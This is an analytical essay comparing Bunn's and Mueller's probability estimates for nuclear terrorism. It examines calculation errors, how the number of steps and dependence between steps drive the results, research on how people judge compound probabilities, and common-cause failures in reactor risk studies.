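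Another of his examples represents better security at nuclear sites. He supposes that upgrades halve the success rates of outsider and insider theft and cut that of black-market purchases by 40 percent. The black-market cut is smaller because better locks do nothing about material that thieves already have. He also supposes that the poorer prospects discourage groups, so that each is 20 percent less likely to make an attempt in a given year. The sum is:

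(0.02 + 0.045 + 0.036 + 0.01) × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.031

With 0.48 attempts a year, the ten-year probability is 14 percent, as Bunn reports. Most of the reduction comes from the lower success rates, which would bring the figure down to 17 percent even if groups tried as often as before.

Bunn thinks real upgrades might achieve more than this. Each country sets its own security rules, so protection tends to be similar within a country but varies widely between countries. Outsiders have a substantial chance of success only where their abilities exceed the local protection. If a few countries have most of the weak sites, modest spending there could remove most of the opportunities. He adds that the threat also varies by country, so Pakistan would need stronger protection than Canada for comparable sites. He also says terrorists may respond to upgrades by improving their capabilities.

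The counterterrorism example contains an error that does affect the result. Bunn supposes that a policy eliminates 20 percent of the groups and makes the remaining groups 40 percent less likely to succeed. The expected number of attempts falls to 1.6 × 0.3 = 0.48 a year. The per-attempt probability should fall to 0.056 × 0.6 = 0.0336. But the article has 0.034 × 0.6 = 0.02, which starts from the yearly probability instead of the per-attempt one. The yearly figure already includes the number of attempts, so the calculation counts them twice. It leads to a ten-year probability of 9.4 percent, which Bunn describes as a threefold reduction. The corrected calculation is:

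Per year: 1 − 0.9664^0.48 = 0.016

Over ten years: 1 − 0.9837^10 = 0.15

The policy would therefore cut the risk roughly in half. (The same few lines contain two harmless misprints, 1 × 0.8 for 2 × 0.8 and .00472 for .0098.)

| Version | Attempts per year | Per attempt | Per year | Over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunn's example | 0.6 | 5.6 percent | 3.4 percent | 29 percent |
| Acquisition and building odds halved | 0.6 | 1.4 percent | 0.8 percent | 8 percent |
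| Better site security | 0.48 | 3.1 percent | 1.5 percent | 14 percent |
| Counterterrorism, as printed | 0.48 | 2.0 percent | 1.0 percent | 9.4 percent |
| Counterterrorism, corrected | 0.48 | 3.4 percent | 1.6 percent | 15 percent |

In the printed version, counterterrorism looks clearly better than site security, but after the correction they are practically equal. This matters to anyone who wants to use the model to choose between them, though it does not undermine Bunn's main recommendation to do both. Together, the two sets of changes would lower the ten-year probability to about 7 percent.

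Because the factors multiply, the proportional effect of a policy depends very little on the disputed total. Someone who thinks a bomb is a hundred times harder to build than Bunn does would still find that the security upgrades cut the risk by a little more than half. They would dispute whether the reduction is worth the money, since it is worth about $600 billion a decade on Bunn's figures but less than $10 billion if the bomb is that much harder to build. The size of the reduction comes directly from the assumption that upgrades halve the success of thefts, which Bunn offers as a hypothetical case rather than a measured effect.

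### Why Bunn ran no simulation

Bunn did not run a Monte Carlo simulation, which analysts often use when their inputs are uncertain. In such a simulation, a computer draws a random value for each input from a chosen distribution, calculates the result, and repeats this many times to show how widely the results spread. Bunn explains in a note that nobody knows what the distributions look like, and that the model is simple enough for a reader to see the effect of each main input without a computer. For example, if the chance of building a bomb falls by a tenth, so does the per-attempt probability.

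Bunn adds that the result is somewhat less sensitive to the number of groups and attempts. The difference is tiny, though. Halving the number of attempts lowers the ten-year probability to 15.9 percent, while halving the per-attempt probability lowers it to 15.7 percent.

His argument works well when one input changes at a time, but less well when several may be wrong together, which is what a simulation is for. Bunn's text allows for one or two groups and for yearly attempt rates between 10 and 40 percent. Combining the low ends gives a ten-year probability of 5.6 percent and combining the high ends gives 37 percent, without changing the chances of acquiring, building or delivering a bomb. The single figure of 29 percent does not show this range. A simulation would have shown it, but with invented distributions it might also have made the range look better established than it was.

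A simulation would not have tested the model's structure either. Bunn cites research on other risk models which found that the choice of structure usually creates far more uncertainty than the input values, and he says he did not try to assess this structural uncertainty. Downes and Hobbs reject using such models for prediction but consider Bunn's a significant contribution because it links each part of a plot to policies that might prevent it.

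### Later versions

Bunn presented the model again in his MIT doctoral dissertation, *Guardians at the Gates of Hell* (2007), with detailed assessments of every input. He also added a method for ranking individual sites and transports by a combination of their security, the local threat, and the amount and quality of the material they hold.

The result did not change. In Arms Control Wonk's *Dick & Matt on the P(Terror Farm)* (2007), the analyst Jeffrey Lewis reported that the dissertation put the annual risk at just over three percent, and called the calculation detailed and plausible. Lewis was responding to the physicist Richard Garwin, who had told Congress that the chance of a terrorist nuclear explosion in an American or European city was perhaps 20 percent a year. Lewis pointed out that this compounds to nearly 90 percent over ten years. His own guess was about a tenth of Garwin's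 annual figure, because the material is so hard to get. That is roughly 2 percent a year, or 18 percent over ten years, which is closer to Bunn's figure than to Garwin's.

Bunn continued to write about the danger. *Nuclear Terrorism Risks* lists his selected publications and talks on it up to 2021, including the 2006 article. None of the later titles mentions a new version of the model.

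## Does the number of steps decide the answer?

Mueller multiplies twenty probabilities and Bunn only three, so the longer list is an obvious possible explanation for the gap between their answers. Checking how much of the gap it explains requires first putting both estimates in the same units.

### The estimates in the same units

Downes and Hobbs write that published estimates differ by up to nine orders of magnitude, or a factor of about a billion. That range mixes Mueller's estimate for a single attempt with Allison's estimate for a whole decade.

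With Bunn's figure of six attempts in a decade, Allison's even chance over ten years works out at about 11 percent per attempt. That is 380 million times Mueller's figure, compared with 1.7 billion times before the conversion. Mixing per-decade and per-attempt figures therefore exaggerates the gap by a factor of between four and five, which is small relative to the gap itself.

Bunn's own figure is 5.6 percent per attempt, or about 1 in 18. That is 59,000 times Mueller's result when the chance of clearing each barrier is one in two, and 195 million times his result when the chance is one in three.

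### Three stages or twenty barriers

Bunn's three stages have probabilities of 20, 40 and 70 percent. Their average is 38 percent (a geometric average, meaning the single number that gives the same product when used three times). Mueller used 33 percent and 50 percent. So two analysts who disagree by a factor of millions about the whole plot chose very similar numbers for a typical step. They applied them to lists of very different lengths:

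| Chance of passing each step | With 3 steps | With 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 33 percent (Mueller's lower figure) | 1 in 27 | 1 in 3.5 billion |
| 38 percent (Bunn's average) | 1 in 18 | 1 in 220 million |
| 50 percent (Mueller's higher figure) | 1 in 8 | 1 in 1.05 million |
| 87 percent | 2 in 3 | 1 in 18 |

With three stages and six attempts over a decade, Mueller's one-in-three chance of success at each stage gives a 20 percent chance of an attack, and his one-in-two chance gives 55 percent. Bunn's estimate of 29 percent lies between them. Applying Bunn's average probability per stage to twenty barriers would produce an estimate similar to Mueller's.

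The factor of 195 million can be split the same way. Seventeen extra barriers, each with a probability of one in three, reduce the product by a factor of 3^17, or about 129 million. The difference between the two men's typical numbers accounts for only the remaining factor of 1.5.

Either list can produce either answer, so this doesn't show that Mueller is wrong. Twenty barriers would give Bunn's 5.6 percent if plotters passed each one 87 percent of the time. Three stages would give Mueller's one in a million if plotters passed each one about 1 percent of the time. Seven of the nine steps that Bunn and two co-authors listed in 2003 belong to an attempt, and they would match his later model if plotters passed them an average of 66 percent of the time. Levi's ten obstacles, each passed 80 percent of the time, give the same overall chance as twenty passed 89 percent of the time.

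### A test for splitting a step

A plot does not become harder because somebody describes it in more detail. If an analyst splits a step into parts, all of which the plotters need, the parts must multiply back to the probability of the original step. For a step S with parts S1, S2 and S3, the chain rule gives:

P(S) = P(S1) × P(S2|S1) × P(S3|S1 and S2)

No factor on the right can exceed 1, so none can be smaller than P(S). If a step has a probability of 40 percent, each of its parts must have a probability of at least 40 percent, and usually much more. If k parts have equal probabilities, each must be 0.4^(1/k), which is 63 percent for two parts, 80 percent for four and 89 percent for eight.

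The parts need not be equal, of course. Take Bunn's 40 percent chance that a group with the material builds a working bomb, and split it into moving the material to a safe place, assembling a team unnoticed, settling on a workable design and making the device. Now imagine 1,000 groups that have the material, with invented numbers for how they fare. 900 of them reach safety, 750 of those assemble a team, 500 settle on a design and 400 finish the device. The conditional probabilities are 90, 83, 67 and 80 percent:

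900/1,000 × 750/900 × 500/750 × 400/500 = 0.4

Suppose the analyst instead gives each of the four parts a 50 percent chance of success, because each sounds difficult and there is no data. Then only about 62 of the 1,000 groups finish, and the probability of the building step falls from 40 percent to 6 percent. In Bunn's model, this would cut the ten-year probability from 29 percent to 5 percent, even though nobody has learned anything new about terrorists or bombs.

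Giving every barrier the same probability fails this test unless that probability changes with the length of the list. If one in three is the right probability for Mueller's entry about unusable material, which he was willing to split into three, then each of the three parts would need a probability of 69 percent to give the same product.

The test can also count against a high estimate. Bunn splits a black-market purchase into obtaining the goods and completing the deal, but gives only a combined probability of 20 percent. Each part must then have a probability of at least 20 percent, and if sellers had real goods in half of all attempts, 40 percent of those deals would have to succeed. Bunn calls the chances of such a deal relatively low, so splitting the step makes his 20 percent look too high.

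When an estimate for the whole sequence doesn't match the product of the estimates for its steps, at least one number is wrong, but the mismatch doesn't show which. Mueller could say that his eight barriers to building a bomb include difficulties that Bunn overlooked, so Bunn should lower his 40 percent. Bunn could say that Mueller's one in three per barrier gives an absurd result when multiplied out. Both replies are legitimate, so it would help to know whether people usually err when they judge a whole sequence or when they judge its parts. Psychologists have studied both.

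### Judging a whole sequence

People tend to overestimate the probability of a sequence of events. In *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973), the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel had people choose between betting on one event and betting on a series of events. *Judgment under Uncertainty*, by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, describes some of the choices. Most people preferred betting on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90 percent red (putting the marble back each time) to betting on drawing red once from a bag that was half red. The seven draws had a 48 percent chance of success, slightly worse than the 50 percent chance for the single draw.

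The same people also undervalued having several chances to succeed. They preferred the single draw from the half-red bag to a bet on getting at least one red marble in seven draws from a bag that was 10 percent red, even though the second bet wins 52 percent of the time. Tversky and Kahneman explain both results by anchoring, in which people start from the probability of a single draw, 90 or 10 percent, and do not adjust it far enough.

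Both structures occur in nuclear terrorism. People will probably overrate the chances of a single attempt when they judge it as a whole, and underrate the risk when they judge a decade of attempts. The respondents to Lugar's survey gave a single number for ten years, so they could have made both errors. Their average of 29 percent was probably too high if they thought mainly about how a plot would unfold, but it may have been too low if they started from the risk in a single year.

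Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, measured how large the first error is when people know the component probabilities fairly well. They showed 29 students five boxes containing solid and striped marbles in different proportions. In each of two rounds, the students watched 40 draws from every box. They then estimated the chance of drawing a given kind of marble from one box, and the chance of drawing two given kinds from two boxes.

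The students overestimated the probabilities for single boxes by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, and those for pairs by 17 to 18. A second round of draws did not reduce the overestimate. In about half of the answers for pairs, they rated the two events together as more likely than one of them alone, which is impossible.

Most students' answers fitted a weighted average better than a product. The researchers tested a version that gives the less likely event 80 percent of the weight. For events with chances of 50 and 80 percent, the correct answer is 0.5 × 0.8 = 40 percent, but this average is 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 80 = 56 percent. A weighted average can never fall below the probability of the least likely step. Anyone who judged a plot this way would give it a one-in-three chance of success even if it had to overcome twenty barriers, each with a one-in-three chance.

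This supports Mueller's complaint about writers who call each obstacle "not impossible". It also casts doubt on Bunn's inputs, because his 40 percent estimate for building a bomb covers several tasks that he judged together.

It is less certain how far the marble results apply to plots, whose steps are one-off events that each help to cause the next. *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions* (Beyth-Marom, 1981) compared repeated events with unique ones, and causally linked events with unlinked ones, and concluded that people use different strategies to judge them. The error also varies with the events being judged. According to *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates* (Costello and Watts, 2017), people rate two events together as more likely than one of them in 80 percent or more of judgements about some events, but very rarely about others.

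Researchers also disagree about the cause. Costello and Watts attribute the error to random noise in reasoning that otherwise follows probability theory. Nilsson and colleagues had found that students whose answers varied more from one occasion to the next did not make the error more often, which is evidence against an earlier explanation of this type.

### Judging the parts

An analyst who multiplies on paper avoids the averaging error but still needs a good estimate for each step. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that people are reluctant to assign high enough probabilities to individual steps. The first marble experiment provides some evidence on this, although the researchers were studying something else.

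On average, the students underestimated high probabilities and overestimated low ones. In two of the boxes, 95 percent of the marbles were solid, and the students had seen 38 solid marbles in every 40 draws, but their average estimates of the chance of drawing a solid one were 83 and 82 percent. For the box with the fewest solid marbles, they had seen 8 in 40, and their average estimate was 32 percent.

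For a single step, 83 percent instead of 95 is a modest error. It becomes serious in a long product:

0.95^20 = 36 percent

0.83^20 = 2.4 percent

The estimate is 15 times too low. When the steps are hard, the same habit makes the estimate too high. If twenty steps each had a true probability of 20 percent but were judged at 32 percent, the estimate would be 12,000 times too high.

Critics of Mueller can't simply cite this bias against him, because its direction depends on the disputed question of how likely plotters are to pass each barrier. If plotters would pass most barriers nine times out of ten, people are likely to underestimate their chances, and a product of twenty estimates will be much too low. But Mueller thinks one in ten is a realistic chance at each barrier, and if he is right, the one in three he used is too high, and so is his product.

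The students also differed widely from one another. Some answered almost at random, which by itself moves an average towards the middle. In a second experiment, where students saw 100 draws from each box in every round, the bias towards the middle was weaker. For a box with 85 percent coloured marbles, the estimates averaged 78 percent in one group and 83 percent in the other. An expert with good evidence about a step may therefore show little of this bias, but few experts have such evidence about nuclear plots.

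### Lists of causes

Other experiments concern how an analyst divides up a question before multiplying anything. The best known uses a fault tree, a diagram that starts from a failure and branches into its possible causes. In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe a 1978 study in which they gave students a fault tree for a car that won't start. The full version had six branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition, engine and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. The students estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch.

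Two other groups saw trees with three of the branches missing. Those failures should have moved into "all other problems", but for the most part they didn't:

| Group | Share given to "other" with the full tree | Share it should have had with three branches missing | Share it got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, first shortened tree | 7.8 percent | 46.8 percent | 14.0 percent |
| Students, second shortened tree | 7.8 percent | 61.1 percent | 22.7 percent |
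| Car mechanics, first shortened tree | 6.0 percent | 44.1 percent | 21.5 percent |

The students spread the missing failures over the causes they could still see. With the first shortened tree, the battery's share rose from 26 to 43 percent. The mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, did only a little better. In a follow-up, people who saw a shortened tree also gave lower estimates of how often cars fail to start. A later experiment, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, found a clearer advantage for people who knew the subject well, though they too failed to adjust completely.

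Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein found that people also considered a branch more important when the tree presented it in two pieces (*Fault Trees*, 2012, a reprint of their original report).

Tversky and Derek Koehler turned such findings into a general theory. In *Support Theory* (1994), they propose that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. The judged probability of a hypothesis H against an alternative A is

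s(H) / (s(H) + s(A))

where s is the support, or strength of evidence, that comes to mind for each description. Unpacking a description into specific cases usually brings more evidence to mind, so it raises s. In one of their studies, people on average attributed 58 percent of deaths to natural causes. Others, who had to judge heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, gave answers that added up to 73 percent.

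One possible explanation is that people take a detailed list as a hint from the experimenter. To rule this out, Tversky and Koehler asked people to take the last digit of their own telephone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. A random digit is no hint, but the average answers for the different digits still added up to more than 100 percent. Doctors at Stanford University made the same error when judging the possible diagnoses of an emergency patient. However, later researchers found questions on which people's answers added up to too little.

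Unpacking can raise or lower an estimate of the risk of nuclear terrorism, depending on what the analyst unpacks. An analyst who judges each of Bunn's four acquisition routes separately will probably arrive at a higher total than one who asks only how likely a group is to get the material. A list of ways to fail has the opposite effect. Mueller's table lists twenty things that could stop a plot, and his essay in *Issues in Science and Technology* adds detail, such as the brokers and money-transmitters who might betray the plotters. Support theory predicts that readers will think failure more likely after seeing such a list, even before anyone multiplies the probabilities.

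Mueller's table is also like a shortened tree in that it leaves out the other routes to a bomb. If his readers resemble the students and mechanics, they will underestimate how likely those routes are. Bunn's model has a similar gap. He states that it includes only four routes, so any route he failed to think of adds nothing to the estimated risk.

### Does splitting improve estimates?

The results so far don't show whether an analyst should split a question at all. Nilsson and colleagues tested one version of this question in their second experiment. All 41 students estimated the chances for single boxes and then for pairs, but only 20 could see their single-box estimates on the screen while judging the pairs. These students overestimated the pairs by 8 percentage points on average, and those who relied on memory by 20. More of the students who could see their estimates also seemed to multiply.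 The weighted average predicted the answers better than multiplication for only 10 of these 20 students, compared with 18 of the 21 who relied on memory.

Writing down the parts therefore helps, at least for two events whose probabilities people have had a chance to learn. The kind of problem also matters. In 1994 Donald MacGregor and Scott Armstrong reported experiments in which some people estimated a quantity directly, while others estimated several factors and multiplied them. Multiplying improved accuracy for extreme and very uncertain quantities, but it often made estimates of other quantities worse.

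A terrorist nuclear attack is clearly uncertain, but Mueller and Bunn disagree about whether its probability is extreme, meaning far outside the range that people can judge directly. MacGregor and Armstrong's problems also had known answers and were divided sensibly, so a bad way of dividing a problem into factors would have shown up.

The form of the split matters too. In 1988, H. V. Ravinder, Don Kleinmuntz and James Dyer analysed random error in a method that resembles Bunn's sum over four routes. The analyst estimates an event's probability under each of several conditions, then averages the results, weighted by how likely each condition is. They found that splitting can make an estimate more reliable if the separate judgements are not much noisier than a direct one, because independent errors partly cancel in the average.

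Errors accumulate in a long product. Suppose an analyst is wrong by a factor of 1.5 at every step. If the errors are independent and as likely to be high as low, they typically leave a product of three steps wrong by a factor of 2 and a product of twenty wrong by a factor of 6. If the errors all run in the same direction, the factors are 3.4 and about 3,300. Independent errors are plausible when the analyst has separate evidence for each step. An analyst who uses one guess for all twenty steps repeats the same error at each, so the product is wrong by that error raised to the twentieth power.

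Checking the step probabilities against an estimate of the overall probability can reveal some of these errors. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Daniel Paleka and colleagues tested whether each language model's forecasts on related questions were consistent, including whether they obeyed the chain rule. They found that the more consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate. But a consistent forecaster can still be badly wrong. Mueller's twenty numbers and Bunn's three, taken separately, both satisfy the chain rule.

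### How much of the gap could bias explain?

The experiments suggest that Bunn may have overestimated the probabilities of his three broad stages and that Mueller may have underestimated those of his twenty narrow ones. If Bunn set all three at twice their true value, his product is eight times too high. Mueller's product might be 15 times too low, like the one based on the students' estimates for the 95 percent boxes. This rough correction for both errors would reduce the ratio of Bunn's figure to Mueller's lower one by a factor of 120, from 195 million to about 1.6 million.

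Biases may be larger for plots than for marbles, since nobody can correct an estimate by counting past attacks. Even so, if Bunn's total is right, the average probability for Mueller's barriers should have been 87 percent instead of 33 percent, a far bigger error than any in the marble experiments. If Mueller's lower total is right, the average probability for Bunn's stages should have been about 1 in 1,500 instead of 38 percent.

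The length of the list explains how the two men could choose similar numbers and get such different answers, but it doesn't justify either answer. To keep the number of steps from deciding the result, an analyst can estimate each stage both as a whole and in parts, then revise the numbers until they agree. For the building stage, Bunn's 40 percent and Mueller's one in three at each of eight barriers can't both be right, so an analyst who finds both reasonable has to give up at least one of them.

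## What happens when success at one step changes the odds of the next?

The chain rule multiplies each step's probability of success for groups that have passed every earlier step. How much these probabilities differ from a typical group's depends on how the steps affect one another.

### How one success affects later steps

Money, skill and secrecy help at many points in a plot. A group that can afford to bribe insiders can probably also afford a workshop, and one that has hidden its preparations for a year is probably good at hiding. Success at an early barrier is therefore evidence of strengths that the group will need again, which raises its odds at the barriers ahead. (Allison's steps that a group must complete before an attempt can begin are the extreme case, because their probability within the attempt is 1.)

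The circumstances of a theft can also affect the odds at more than one step. A state that guards its nuclear material badly may keep poor records of it too, so a theft there would be both easier to commit and harder to notice. Allison quotes Porter Goss, then CIA director, who told a Senate committee in 2005 that he could not account for some of Russia's material. Help from insiders might also improve the terrorists' odds at several of Mueller's early barriers at once. Bunn notes that insiders helped in the known cases where outsiders stole nuclear material.

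Success can also make the next step harder, as when an open theft starts a search. Suppose half of all attempts use force, which obtains the material 40 percent of the time but leaves a 20 percent chance of escaping the search. The other half use stealth, which obtains it 10 percent of the time but leaves an 80 percent chance of escape. Either method then succeeds 8 percent of the time. An analyst who multiplied the average chance of theft (25 percent) by the average chance of escape (50 percent) would get 12.5 percent, more than one and a half times the true figure.

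Each recruit brings skills but may betray the plot. If every member independently has a 2 percent chance of talking, a team of 10 keeps its secret 82 percent of the time, and a team of 30 only 55 percent.

Positive dependence, where one success raises the odds of the next, could change Mueller's answer far more than negative dependence could. Suppose each of his twenty barriers, faced alone, would stop two thirds of all groups. If the same third of groups gets past every barrier, the overall probability is one in three. If different groups get past different barriers, there might be no group that gets past all twenty, and the probability would be zero. Independence gives one in 3.5 billion, which is already practically zero, so negative dependence could barely lower it. Bunn's 5.6 percent could change less in proportion. If his three probabilities were average rates for all groups, the overall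 probability could be anywhere from zero to 20 percent, the rate for his hardest stage.

### A few very capable groups

Suppose that 1 percent of groups pass each of 20 barriers with a probability of 0.95, and the other 99 percent pass each with a probability of 0.5. Within each type, the barriers are independent. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody knows how many such groups exist, if any.

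The average chance of passing the first barrier is

0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.5045

Multiplying this figure by itself for all twenty barriers gives about 1 in 900,000. But the true average success rate is

0.01 × 0.95^20 + 0.99 × 0.5^20 = 0.0036

or about 1 in 280, which is roughly 3,100 times higher. Following a million attempts through the barriers shows where the difference comes from:

| Barriers passed | Capable groups left | Ordinary groups left | Chance of passing the next barrier |
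|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 990,000 | 50 percent |
| 5 | 7,738 | 30,938 | 59 percent |
| 10 | 5,987 | 967 | 89 percent |
| 15 | 4,633 | 30 | 95 percent |
| 20 | 3,585 | 1 | |

Each barrier stops half of the ordinary groups that reach it but only one in twenty of the capable ones. After eight barriers, most of the remaining groups are capable. An analyst who assumes a 50 percent chance of passing the sixteenth barrier is using the rate for ordinary groups, nearly all of which have dropped out by then.

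Using Bunn's figure of six attempts in a decade, a success rate of 1 in 280 gives a 2 percent chance of an attack, while the mistaken product gives 1 in 146,000.

Nearly all of the risk comes from the capable minority. Lowering the ordinary groups' chance at each step to one in three, as in Mueller's second calculation, still leaves an overall chance of about 1 in 280. Lowering the capable groups' chance from 95 to 80 percent gives 1 in 8,600, and lowering it to 60 percent gives 1 in 760,000. So Mueller could reply that no group is anywhere near 95 percent, because even the best plotters would have to rely on criminals and luck. That may be true, but a guess about typical groups does not support a claim about the best ones. To produce Bunn's 5.6 percent, about 16 percent of attempts would have to come from groups with a 95 percent chance at each step.

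### An unknown pass rate

Dependence can also come from the analyst's own uncertainty. Suppose every group has the same chance p of passing every barrier, but the analyst has no idea what p is and treats all values from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The average value of p is one in two, and (1/2)^20 is about one in a million. But the expected probability of passing all twenty barriers is the average of p^20:

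∫₀¹ p^20 dp = 1/21

This is also an illustration and not an estimate. The result makes more sense one barrier at a time. The chance of passing the first barrier is 1/2. Passing it is evidence that p is high, so the chance at the second is 2/3, at the third 3/4, and at the twentieth 20/21. The chain rule then gives

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × ... × 20/21 = 1/21

because every number except the first numerator and the last denominator cancels.

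The average rate alone gives the wrong answer because errors in the two directions do not cancel after twenty multiplications. Compared with the product when p is 50 percent, the product is 38 times as large at 60 percent and 1/87 as large at 40 percent, so the average of those two products is 19 times as large.

Total ignorance about p is an extreme assumption, and 89 percent of the 1/21 comes from values of p above 0.9, which Mueller would reject. But narrower ranges also raise the estimate. If p is equally likely to be anywhere between 40 and 60 percent, the answer is 1 in 190,000 instead of one in a million. A range from 0 to 67 percent, which averages Mueller's one in three, gives 1 in 70,000 instead of 1 in 3.5 billion. Anyone who uses a single pass rate for all twenty steps therefore needs to say how sure they are of it.

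### Dependence between years

Over a decade the terrorists need only one success, so positive dependence lowers the estimate instead of raising it. Bunn's example has a yearly risk of 3.4 percent, which gives 29 percent over ten years if the years are independent. Suppose instead that the yearly risk is either 0 or 6.8 percent, with equal odds, and stays the same throughout the decade. The average for any one year is still 3.4 percent, but the ten-year risk is

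0.5 × (1 − 0.932^10) = 0.25

The estimate drops from 29 to 25 percent because the attacks now cluster in the same decades, and a second attack in a decade adds nothing to the chance of at least one. A more uneven split lowers the estimate further. If there is a one in ten chance that the yearly risk is 34 percent, and otherwise it is zero, the ten-year risk is only 10 percent.

Some dependence between years is very likely, because the same groups and badly guarded sites can persist for a long time. Bunn's own account of the history suggests this, with no capable group for about four decades and then one or two. Negative dependence is also possible, for example if one attack led governments to prevent any more for years. Negative dependence could raise the ten-year figure to at most 34 percent, the sum of the ten yearly risks.

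The same uncertainty can raise the estimated chance that one attempt succeeds and limit how much further attempts add. With the unknown pass rate above, each attempt has a 1 in 21 chance. If six attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 25 percent. If all six share the same unknown p, it is 11 percent, because they will probably all fail if p is low.

### Common-cause failure in reactors

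Reactor engineers faced the same problem when they tried to estimate the odds of an accident. A reactor has several safety systems, and a serious accident usually requires more than one thing to go wrong. *WASH-1400* (Bartel, 2016), a history named after the report number of the *Reactor Safety Study*, describes an early attempt to calculate the odds. In 1953 the statistics director at General Electric's Hanford works, which made plutonium for weapons, proposed examining each event in a "chain of events" separately and then combining the results. Eight months later the company concluded that it could not get realistic probabilities, partly because it was hard to imagine all the possible paths to failure.

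The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Analysis of Comments on the Draft WASH-1400 Report* (1975) describes how Rasmussen's team handled dependent failures, which they knew from the beginning were a major uncertainty. For one reactor, the event trees contained about 130,000 possible accident sequences. Many were physically meaningless. If the electric power has failed, for instance, the probability that an electric pump works is zero. Removing such sequences left about 650, and dropping those too unlikely to affect the total left 78. Only 27 of these involved the failure of two safety systems, and none involved more than two.

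The team's figure for a very large accident was still about as small as Mueller's. A typical sequence multiplied five factors:

| Factor | Approximate probability |
|---|---|
| A pipe breaks, in a given year | 1 in 1,000 |
| A safety system fails | 1 in 100 |
| The containment building fails in a particular way | 1 in 10 |
| The weather is unfavourable | 1 in 10 |
| Many people are in the path of the radioactivity | 1 in 100 |
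| All five together | 1 in a billion |

The team defended this product by noting that it did not depend on any safety system being almost perfect. The weather and population figures came from measurements. The containment figure assumed that the core had already melted, and a molten core would almost certainly break the containment one way or another. Even if the safety system were certain to fail, the total would rise only a hundredfold. Earlier analysts had sometimes put the chance of a single system failing at one in a hundred million or less.

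The team also looked for groups of components that might fail together for a reason nobody had identified. They recalculated the results as if each group were a single component, with the failure probability of the member least likely to fail. This is the upper limit on the probability that the whole group fails, reached when the failures are perfectly dependent, like the one in three for Mueller's barriers. The results did not change significantly.

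The draft came out in August 1974. On March 22, 1975, a fire broke out at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, in the room below the control room for two of its reactors. The fire damaged cables for the safety systems and their backups (Lochbaum, 2016, *Nuclear Plant Accidents*). It disabled all of one reactor's emergency core cooling systems and most of the other's. The staff prevented a meltdown by other means.

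The draft had no figure for large electrical fires, because the team had judged them unlikely to cause a major release. After the US Environmental Protection Agency raised the fire in its comments, the team calculated how close it had come to causing a meltdown. In the most dangerous phase, four remedies would all have had to fail:

0.4 × 0.06 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.003

One such fire had occurred in about 200 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). The chance of a meltdown from this cause was therefore about 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, a fifth of the risk from all the other causes in the study combined. The team concluded that the fire did not undermine its overall results.

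This calculation also treated the four failures as independent because there were enough staff to work on several repairs at once. But all the repairs would have taken place in the same damaged plant, so whatever slowed one could have slowed the others. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also reports that when the team made three of the repair times 50% longer, the chance of a meltdown given the fire rose to about 0.01. The yearly risk rose to 1 in 20,000, as high as the risk from all the other causes combined.

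Engineers call such events common-cause failures. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, define them as multiple failures with a shared cause, and warn that they can cancel the benefit of having backups. The beta-factor model, which dates from the same year as the fire, is a simple way to include them. It assumes that a fraction β of each component's failures come from a cause that disables all the similar components at once. If each of n components fails with probability q, the chance that all of them fail is approximately

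βq + ((1 − β)q)^n

If three backup pumps each fail once in 100 demands and their failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million demands. If 5 percent of each pump's failures instead come from a shared cause that disables every pump, all three fail together about once in 2,000 demands (0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005). A fourth pump would barely help, because the shared cause would disable it too.

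Analysts still make this kind of adjustment. When a component is found to be defective, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission raises the probability that its backups have the same defect, and this increase often accounts for a substantial part of the assessed risk.

As with the pumps, one event could disable several of the barriers to a nuclear plot. The collapse of a state might weaken the guards, the record-keeping and the border controls at the same time. Suppose that 1 in 100 attempts benefits from an event that removes ten of Mueller's barriers, and that the chance of passing each of the other ten is still one in three. The overall chance of success becomes 1 in 5.9 million, which is about 590 times higher than Mueller's figure but still far below Bunn's. If an event removed all twenty barriers in even one attempt in a thousand, the overall chance would be at least one in a thousand.

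Engineers can estimate β from records of equipment failures, but for nuclear plots any such fraction would be a guess.

### Adding dependence to the two calculations

Mueller would first have to say whether his one in three describes a typical group or one that has passed all the earlier barriers. If it describes a typical group, he also needs to say which barriers depend on the same strengths. A group's pass rates might be similar within each of the four categories in his list (material, people and secrecy, construction, and delivery) but unrelated between them. Giving each category its own unknown rate produces a result between full independence and a single rate for all twenty barriers:

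| Dependence between barriers | Average pass rate of one in two | Average pass rate of one in three |
|---|---|---|
| None, as in Mueller's calculation | 1 in 1.05 million | 1 in 3.5 billion |
| One unknown rate per category | 1 in 1,080 | 1 in 3.6 million |
| One unknown rate for all twenty | 1 in 21 | 1 in 70,000 |

These figures are again illustrations, because they assume the unknown rates are spread evenly, from 0 to 100 percent in the middle column and from 0 to 67 percent in the last. When Mueller conceded that his barriers interact, he allowed for a thousandfold error. That margin would just cover the category version, which raises his result by a factor of 971, but not a single shared rate, which raises it by a factor of 50,000.

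Bunn's calculation needs less correction because its probability of building a bomb applies to a group that has already acquired the material, which is the conditional probability that the chain rule requires. His general equations also allow the odds to differ between groups and attempts, and he makes them equal in the example only for simplicity. But it is not clear that he had groups able to steal the material in mind when he chose 40 percent. The study he cites considered what a small group could do with the material, not specifically a group able to steal it.

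Suppose his three figures are averages for a strong group and a weak one, which make equal numbers of attempts:

| Stage | Strong group | Weak group | Average | Average among groups that reach the stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | 30 percent | 10 percent | 20 percent | 20 percent |
| Building | 60 percent | 20 percent | 40 percent | 50 percent |
| Delivery | 90 percent | 50 percent | 70 percent | 86 percent |

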